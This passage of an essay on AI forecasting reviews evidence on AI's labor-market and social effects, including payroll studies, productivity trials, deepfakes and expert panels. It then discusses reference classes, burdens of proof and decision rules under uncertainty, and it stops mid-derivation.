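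The most detailed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people therefore had 19% fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than if employment there had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

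The gap seems to have opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. A general downturn would not obviously produce that pattern.

But education could explain much of the gap. Young workers' employment fell about 18 percentage points further in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference shrank to 9 points. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it shrank to 8, which is too small to distinguish from chance in their data. Young graduates may therefore be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers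 reply that AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what colleges teach. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

The most common explanation, higher interest rates, is weaker. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that rates affected hiring in general but did not especially affect young workers in exposed jobs. In their later data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result.

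Other studies have found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that Americans' mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT appeared than it did when the internet was spreading. These results may be compatible with the payroll data, because a study of people who already have jobs can miss people who were never hired, and young workers are too few to change the national mix much.

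Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to a small share of all jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. Employment growth there fell 21 percentage points behind, which equals at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Still, a 23-year-old who can't find a first job may suffer for years.

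### Work that AI does

METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers chose 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR consulted had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

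The trial is good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. But we can't infer much from it about AI at the end of 2026, because the programmers used early-2025 models on code they already understood better than almost anyone.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result was statistically significant. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes the use of the study as proof of an 18% boost, which some people cited it for.

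The true saving could be much larger than 18%. Many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for that reason. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the real saving is 25%. If the programmer withholds the five tasks where AI helps, the experiment will find no saving. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up programmers by late 2025 but couldn't tell by how much.

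Executives have also forecast how much code AI would write. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The same week, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the likely share at 20% to 30%. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was already writing about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, at the end of 2024, so Krishna's figure was close to the existing share, at least for that group. Amodei's 90% prediction had not come true for the software industry as a whole by September 2025, when the six months ended. By October he said it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

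The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much more programmers get done. Daniotti and colleagues found that AI use at late-2024 levels raised programmers' output by only a few percent. Besides writing code, programmers have to decide what to build, check the result and fix it when it fails.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether AI can replace paid work. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They gave AI agents the instructions and files the freelancers had received, and people judged whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on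 41.3% in November 2026. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

This changes whether a client would bother to try AI. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and checking an AI agent's attempt takes $20 worth of the client's time. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client has to check 40 attempts on average to get one usable project, which costs $800. At 41.3%, the cost is about $48. The client would have lost money by using AI in 2025 but might save money by using it in 2026, even though AI still fails on most projects. The index covers only work that a person can finish alone from written instructions, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs.

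### Elections, companions and college majors

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It warned that false content, including AI-generated content, could disrupt elections in several large countries. But in October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that making false stories easier to produce would have little effect, because such stories were already plentiful and most people paid little attention to them.

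The skeptics' forecasts for the 2024 elections were more accurate. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database. Half were not meant to deceive anyone; some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result.

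Some deepfakes were malicious. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of voters a phone message in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote. Researchers could have missed content in private messages, and a shift of a few hundred votes would be hard to detect. The studies are good evidence against large effects in 2024 but weak evidence about later elections, because today's fakes are more convincing.

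The focus on elections also drew attention away from a harm already visible. In 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornography made without the subject's consent, and that nearly all the victims were women.

Few of the best-known forecasts stressed that people would turn to chatbots for company. In a 2013 study, Frey and Osborne listed social perception and caring for others among the things computers did badly. One hint had come from ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. He was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

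In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

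Researchers don't yet know whether AI companions do more harm than good. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to one, about as much as after talking to another person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who chose to use a chatbot more ended up lonelier and socialized less. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have been more inclined to use one. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to teenagers who grow up with a companion.

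AI, or at least fear of it, has also affected what people study. In February 2024 Huang told an audience in Dubai that the industry's aim was to make programming unnecessary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projected that the number of software developers would grow by 17.9% from 2023 to 2033. Students seem to find Huang's forecast more believable. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in the fall of 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Graduate enrollment fell by 27% over the same two years, though a drop in foreign students may explain some of that.

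The drop in enrollment is evidence of what students expect, but it doesn't show how many programmers employers will need. Enrollment also fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000 and later recovered. If today's students are wrong about demand, as people who took Hinton's advice about radiology were, employers could be short of programmers around 2030.

### What forecasters now expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, about 80% of respondents thought that the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026 (Pethokoukis, 2026, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*). The share was about the same among economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Nobody will be able to grade this forecast without a more precise definition of "much like".

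The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel that answers more precise questions. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

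These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The experts' overall probability for 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. Their overall probability for 2039 is about 20%, since they gave that date a 25% probability on the same assumption. Employers and governments planning for the 2030s shouldn't treat a 20% chance of such a change as zero.

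The panel has tended to underestimate AI's capability. It forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure.

The panel did worse on mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*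 (2026). An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given about a 5% chance of such a result by then.

Panel members have since somewhat raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The groups disagree more about whether the effects will be good. Over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expect a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42% of the public. Yet 68.4% of the experts also expect people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Many experts must therefore think AI will do good overall despite this harm.

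### Wrong, early or undecided

The clearest failures are forecasts that underestimated what AI could do. Krishna's forecast of 20% to 30% was too low for the companies that use AI most. Anyone who concluded from the first Remote Labor Index score that AI would be useless to freelancers' clients for years was wrong within thirteen months. There were also errors in the other direction. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI was helping them, and deepfakes did not swing the 2024 elections in the way people feared.

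Amodei's forecast about code came true roughly on time at Anthropic, but not across the industry by the date he gave. The share of code written by AI has kept rising since.

The forecast about entry-level jobs runs until May 2030. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations widened by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by the deadline, well short of half even if AI caused all of it. Amodei's forecast will be right only if the losses accelerate. They might, since the models of November 2026 are far more capable than those employers were using when the payroll data ended. Unemployment of 10% would require a much larger change, because there has been no general loss of jobs so far.

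Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's productivity forecasts both run into the 2030s, and Goldman didn't expect a measurable effect before 2027. Growth of about 2% a year is consistent with both forecasts, but it is evidence against predictions that AI would have transformed national output by now.

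## The argument for symmetric caution and the objections to it

Growth of about 2% a year can't yet show whether Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs is right about AI, so people have to make plans before the evidence is in. Many of them treat their own side's forecast as the one to believe until somebody refutes it. The argument against doing this has four steps:

1. Forecasters have often expected too much of new technologies, and often too little.
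2. The causes of both errors still affect forecasts about AI.
3. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which error will turn out larger.
4. Neither side may therefore treat its forecast as the default, the view that stands until someone disproves it.

### Testing the steps

The graded collections of old forecasts support the claim that both errors are common, but they don't show that they are equally common. Even a moderate imbalance would be only weak evidence about the direction of error in a new forecast. If 60% of past forecasts had been too high and 40% too low, and we knew nothing else about the new one, the odds that it was too high would be only three to two.

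People sometimes apply humanity's poor record of predicting disruptive technology to only one side. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) calls this record "abysmal" and offers it as one reason not to panic when someone gives AI a better than 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. The record does justify doubting that figure, but it doesn't support a reassuring forecast either, because people who expected little harm or little change made some of the mistakes.

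Forecasters can still err in both directions, because companies that sell AI benefit from bold forecasts and slow reorganization in offices can hide a technology's value. A single forecaster's accuracy can also vary by subject, as Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like shows. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls the essay's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the point about society.

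The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nobody can tell which error will be larger, because sometimes people can. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were much better for computers than for anything else. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI test scores, so a careful person would now adjust such estimates upward. The claim holds only for broader questions, such as how AI will affect the economy and society over several decades. Anyone with a method for answering those should publish it so that others can check it against past cases.

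The conclusion then follows, but it is modest. One forecast can still be much likelier than the other, but each side owes reasons.

Each side often feels that it has nothing to prove. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. In *AI is not a normal technology*, for example, the blogger theahura (2026) calls it "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain if AI can do everything better than people. This isn't a tautology, because people might keep the jobs in which they have a comparative advantage, as Herbert Simon argued in 1960, or those in which customers prefer a person.

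### Who has to prove what

Some people accept that everyone owes reasons but think that those who expect a transformation owe more of them. Fisher and Severini take this view. They identify three questions that anyone forecasting AI's long-run effects has to answer, openly or by assumption:

- Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could people tell if they had built one?
- Over what spans of time does it make sense to predict technology?
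- Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

They argue that anyone who believes AGI is near must also believe that such intelligence is feasible and recognizable, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. If someone gives each claim a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are true is only 34%.

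People who claim certainty bear the heaviest burden of proof. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was more certain that machines would bring about a "singularity", a radical break in human history, than of how they would do it. Ray Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity humanity's destiny. Nick Bostrom claims more modestly that such a change is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible.

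But "little will change" is also a prediction, and it depends on answers to the same three questions. Fisher and Severini compare the bottlenecks that hold back progress with the innovations that overcome them. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and accelerates if innovations do. A century of steady progress would require the two to stay roughly in balance throughout, which is a fairly specific prediction.

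They also cite a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. To keep producing ideas at the same rate, the world would have to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.5% a year. Someone who forecasts steady growth to 2100 has to explain who will do that research as population growth slows.

Fisher and Severini place the philosopher Margaret Boden among the "strong" skeptics, who think that long-range forecasts are either meaningless or a poor use of attention. If such forecasts are meaningless, then so are long-range forecasts of little change.

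A transformation may also require fewer conditions than Fisher and Severini list. John Searle argued that a computer program can't really understand anything, but a machine that proves theorems or completes freelance projects affects mathematicians and freelancers whether or not he was right. Progress also doesn't have to remain exponential. Electric motors transformed factories without exponential progress, and one large advance in AI could transform offices. The full list applies better to Kurzweil's forecast than to a forecast that AI will reorganize most office work by 2050.

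The appropriate burden of proof depends on the starting probability. In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says that such forecasts first struck him as too wild. He then tried several ways of turning that reaction into a number.

One method uses only how long people have been trying. Suppose they began in 1956 and had failed for 65 years by 2021. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance of success in the next 15 years at:

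1 − (65 + 1) ÷ (65 + 15 + 1) = 19%

A more elaborate version that also includes growth in researchers and computing power gave a best guess of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate for 2060 was about 50%. Moving from 13% to 50% takes substantial but not extraordinary evidence, nearly seven times as likely to appear if transformative AI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't.

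Another method starts from the number of centuries in human history. Karnofsky began with odds of about one in 1,000 that this century is the most important one, based on a generous count of past and future centuries, and put the final probability at 15% to 30%. Reaching even 15% requires evidence about 180 times as likely if his hypothesis is true as if it is false. The two methods require such different amounts of evidence because they compare the present with different groups of cases.

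The burden of proof also changes as evidence arrives. According to theahura, people who expected AI to succeed at a new task once had to prove it, and now skeptics should have to explain why it would fail. After the results of 2026, that is fair for many tasks done on a computer, but not yet for forecasts of how soon employers will reorganize their businesses.

### Choosing the reference class

If the starting probability depends on which past cases a forecaster chooses, that choice largely determines the forecast. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) presents the choice as a single question, "Is artificial intelligence normal?"

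The best-known case for answering yes is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and assume it will spread in similar ways unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades, because companies have to turn each new ability into a product and customers then have to change how they work.

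They are particularly confident that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The software company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the tool missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating what doctors already knew.

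The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and soon far surpass people. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that hospitals and courts are unusually cautious, and that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions were different, but the gap shows that the two sides disagree even about how widely AI is already used.

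Other forecasters compare AI with the rise of farming and of industry. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of economic history into hunting, farming and industry, and found that each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so one that grew a hundred times faster would double in about 12 weeks. Hanson wrote that the pattern, which rests on only two transitions, "weakly suggests" another such acceleration within a century.

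A third position is that nothing like AI has existed before. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) raises the possibility that AI is an "alien mind" to which comparisons with past technologies don't apply. If so, the history of those technologies can't support either alarm or reassurance about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that AI catastrophes have neither a useful reference class nor a precise model. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the chance of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter above 40%. The group admits that AI catastrophes are harder to forecast, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

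The group also cites economist Tyler Cowen's description of the early March 2020 debate about Covid-19. "Growthers" extrapolated the curve of infections, while "base-raters" relied on how rarely the world changes quickly. The growthers were right. But Covid is a selected example, and people were wrong to fear Halley's Comet in 1910. The growthers could also count new infections every day, whereas nobody has a comparable count for AI catastrophes.

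The choice of reference class can therefore decide a forecast, as the objection holds, but that doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because a class can suit one part of the forecast and not another. Electricity may be a good guide to how quickly companies reorganize, but it is of little use for forecasting computer crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They expect slow economic effects because adoption is slow, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to retrain its staff. Thompson accepts their economic argument but is much more worried about misuse, and these positions are consistent.

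A forecaster who can't decide between classes can also use several. Suppose someone gives a 60% weight to "AI is like electricity", 30% to "AI is like the Industrial Revolution" and 10% to "AI is like nothing before it", and thinks that the chance of explosive growth this century is 2%, 15% and 50% respectively:

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 50% = 10.7%

Almost half of the total comes from the class that the forecaster considers least likely. Forecasters can therefore report the 2% only if they are nearly certain, rather than fairly sure, that AI is normal.

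Forecasters can also specify what would make them change classes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a July conference that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. This commitment is useful, and it goes further than the 2025 guide, in which he and Kapoor denied that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence but admitted that it would make them more likely to be wrong. They also wrote there that a new breakthrough in capability shouldn't count against their view, since they expect slow effects even from rapid progress. That is consistent, but most of the evidence against them would then have to come from adoption, and could arrive late.

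### Keeping both peaks

Another objection is that even-handedness leads to a compromise that nobody believes. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the economy will grow by 2% a year and a 20% chance that it will grow by 15%. The average is:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%

After thirty years, growth of 2% makes an economy 1.8 times as large, and growth of 15% makes it 66 times as large. Growth of 4.6% makes it 3.9 times as large, an outcome the forecaster thinks won't happen. A government that planned its pensions and power stations around 4.6% would be unprepared for either of the outcomes it considered possible.

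Symmetric caution should leave such a forecast with two peaks, one at each outcome. New evidence can raise one peak and lower the other, but averaging them discards most of what the forecaster knows. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), Tom Davidson similarly concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

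A forecast in the middle can still be reasonable if there are independent reasons for it. Moll and Imas expect growth of 4% to 5%, which happens to include 4.6%, but they get there by considering what would speed an economy up and what would hold it back, not by averaging the forecasts of two camps.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against mixing their view with that of *AI 2027*. The two views describe different chains of causes, so a blend could contradict itself. If they are wrong, they say, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". They think that compromise often fails as policy too. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is an ordinary technology, it would mainly give those companies too much power. Making AI widely available would avoid concentrating power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A mix of the two policies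 could fail both to contain a superintelligence and to prevent the concentration of power.

This is a good argument against blending, but it doesn't require anyone to pick one view and ignore the other. A person can assign 70% probability to one coherent account and 30% to another without believing a mixture of them.

### When one mistake costs more

Some people object that treating the two errors alike is reckless because one does more harm than the other. They are right about the harm, but that difference should affect what people do without changing what they believe.

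Suppose a government is deciding how many retraining places to fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Each unused place wastes $1,000, and each missing place costs $4,000 in lost work and extra benefits. If *p* is the probability that someone will need one more place, the government should add it whenever:

4,000 × *p* > 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

This holds as long as *p* is above one in five. The government should therefore keep adding places until there is only a 20% chance that it will need more, which is the 80th percentile of its forecast. In general:

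percentile to plan for = cost of too little ÷ (cost of too little + cost of too much) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

If the median forecast is that 100,000 workers will need retraining and the 80th percentile is 300,000, the government should fund 300,000 places. It can still believe that 100,000 is as likely to be too high as too low. Officials should not raise the forecast itself to 300,000 to justify the spending, because the next department to use the figure may add its own safety margin.

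The rule is less helpful when a forecast has two peaks. With an 80% chance of 2% growth and a 20% chance of 15%, the 80th percentile lies on the boundary between them. The rule leads to planning for 2% if preparing too little does three times as much harm as preparing too much, but for 15% if it does five times as much. Few people could estimate those harms precisely enough to choose, which is one reason to look for plans that work tolerably in both cases.

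Preparing too little isn't always the worse mistake, either. The AI Futures Project lists problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled, including antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the harm that precautions can do. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, partly because it feared that criminals would use encryption. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they could have done far more harm than they prevented.

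The four-to-one ratio therefore has to come from the specific policy. A system for reporting AI accidents does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Licensing every powerful AI model could do a great deal of harm, because a few companies might end up controlling the technology, and a flaw in one popular model could then affect everyone who relied on it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think a government needs a stronger justification when it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet. Symmetric caution is compatible with this unequal standard, which concerns when a government may use its power over people, not which forecast is more likely. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest one way to prepare without overregulating. They want governments to build up expert staff, legal powers and access to information now, with little burden on AI companies,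 and to regulate if the need becomes clear.

### Delay and vagueness

Uncertainty can easily become an excuse for doing nothing. The AI Futures Project objects to people who are very uncertain about a danger but act as though they were certain of safety. Waiting is sensible when the choice will be just as easy later and better evidence is coming. A school, for example, can wait a year to buy an AI tutor and will probably get a better one. But if a government delays collecting data on whom employers hire, it can't go back later and observe their hiring in 2026.

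People can use the same uncertainty to excuse hasty action. Someone who can't estimate a danger has no more reason to assume the worst than the best, and a law passed in a panic may be hard to repeal.

Vagueness is the subtler problem, because a forecast that makes no definite claims can look balanced. The AI Futures Project complains that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability and a date for transformative AI. When its members ask what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview and that people's choices could still lead to very different futures.

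The objection to scenarios has merit, since social effects are hard to foresee, as Kokotajlo's essay showed. But a forecaster who can't describe 2035 can still estimate the chance that American unemployment will exceed 10% in some year before then. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also calls their view the "median outcome" while declining to quantify probabilities. A median is a claim about probability, with even odds on either side, so they could reasonably say what lies on each side of theirs and by what date.

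They are more precise elsewhere. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both claims. The AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI within two to ten years. That range is wide, but anyone can check whether the forecast failed once the ten years are over.

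Planners can avoid both problems without claiming to know more than they do. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends labeling any assumption a policy is based on and considering what would follow if it were wrong. A ministry of education, for example, might write that its ten-year plan assumes employers will keep hiring graduates at the current rate, and that it will revise the plan if graduate hiring falls by a fifth over any two-year period.

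## Forecasting and deciding under deep uncertainty

A ministry that promises to revise its plan if graduate hiring falls by a fifth has stated what would prove its assumption wrong. Forecasters can be equally specific about what would prove their AI forecasts wrong. Even good forecasts will leave some uncertainty, so people also need ways to choose a plan without knowing the probabilities.

### Questions that have answers

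To be scored, a forecast needs a probability, a deadline, an exactly defined event, and a source for determining whether the event happened. For example, a forecaster might give a probability that US employment of general office clerks will be at least 25% lower in May 2035 than in May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The forecaster should decide in advance what to do if the bureau stops publishing the figure or merges clerks with another occupation.

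A forecast about a single threshold gives little idea of how large the change might be. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a 25% fall might think a 50% fall is almost as likely or nearly impossible, so it helps to ask about both. Forecasters also need a separate question about whether the change is good or bad for clerks, such as whether most people who worked as clerks in 2026 will earn less in 2035, after inflation.

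Forecasters can't learn much from a question that stays open for nine years, so they should add some that close sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how such forecasts did in 2025. As a group, participants were about right on benchmark scores, but they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Someone who checked only the benchmark forecasts would have missed both errors.

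### Multiplying along the chain

The question about clerks depends on several links, and a forecaster can estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probabilities here are invented:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2030, AI can do most of a clerk's tasks as well as a person | 70% |
| If so, half of large employers use it for this work by 2033 | 50% |
| If both happen, clerks' employment falls by at least 25% by 2035 | 40% |

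The chance of the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14%. But clerks could also lose jobs in other ways, such as a long recession or employers moving the work abroad. Suppose the chance of a 25% fall is 5% if either of the first two links fails. They both hold with a probability of 35%, so at least one fails with a probability of 65%:

0.14 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 17%

A common mistake is to multiply overall probabilities instead of conditional ones. If AI has a 70% chance of gaining an ability, the 35% overall chance that employers adopt it already includes the doubt about capability, and so does the 17% overall chance that employment falls. Multiplying the three figures gives only 4%, because it counts that doubt three times. Skeptics who multiply a long list of obstacles should check that they haven't done this.

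Writing out the chain also shows how much a piece of news should change the forecast. If AI reached the required ability tomorrow, the forecast would rise from 17% to about 23% (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05). If surveys then showed that half of large employers were using it, the forecast would rise to 40%. In this example, evidence of adoption changes the forecast more than even a decisive demonstration of ability.

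The last link is welfare. Suppose there is a 60% chance that most former clerks will earn less if employment falls that far. The chance that both happen is then about 10%, lower than the 17% chance of the fall in employment alone, because many clerks might retire or find better jobs.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions about policies too. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help much if the official can't tell whether a proposed policy would change that chance. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to predict, under several hypothetical conditions, how much AI progress would speed up and how this would affect society.

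Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause. A forecaster may expect higher unemployment if Congress expands unemployment benefits, but only because Congress is more likely to expand them when people are losing their jobs. To estimate the policy's effect, the forecaster has to compare outcomes with and without the expansion, given the same economic conditions when Congress decides.

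### Using more than one model

A forecaster who can't choose between models can give each a weight, as with reference classes. It is then possible to work out in advance how new evidence should change the weights. Suppose three models differ on whether half of large employers will use AI for clerical work by the end of 2029:

| Model of adoption | Weight now | Chance it gives the event | Weight if the event happens | Weight if it doesn't |
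|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 36% | 27% |
| Fast | 20% | 80% | 48% | 6% |

The combined forecast is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 33%. If the event happens, Bayes's rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the event, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The fast model then goes from the lowest weight to the highest. The last two columns follow from the first two, so a forecaster who can't accept them doesn't believe the numbers they started with.

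Mixing models helps only if they differ in important ways. Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI forecasting relies on a small number of models, many of them based on trends in computing power, and that outsiders have rarely tested them. Five models that share a doubtful input are closer to one independent model than to five. Reserving some weight for the possibility that every model is wrong is also sensible, although that possibility doesn't provide a forecast by itself.

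### How uncertainty grows with distance

A forecast for 2046 should have a wider range than one for 2028. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how much wider the range should be for technology costs. They assume that a cost falls by the same average percentage each year, plus or minus a random surprise, and that the effect of each surprise lasts. If solar panels become unexpectedly cheap this year, next year's fall starts from that lower price.

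Let *K* be the typical size of a yearly surprise, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and projects it *t* years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New surprises accumulate. Each adds *K*² to the variance, the average squared error, so after *t* years they have added *tK*².
- The estimated trend may be wrong. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The same mistake repeats every year, which multiplies the error by *t* and its variance by *t*².

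Adding these gives:

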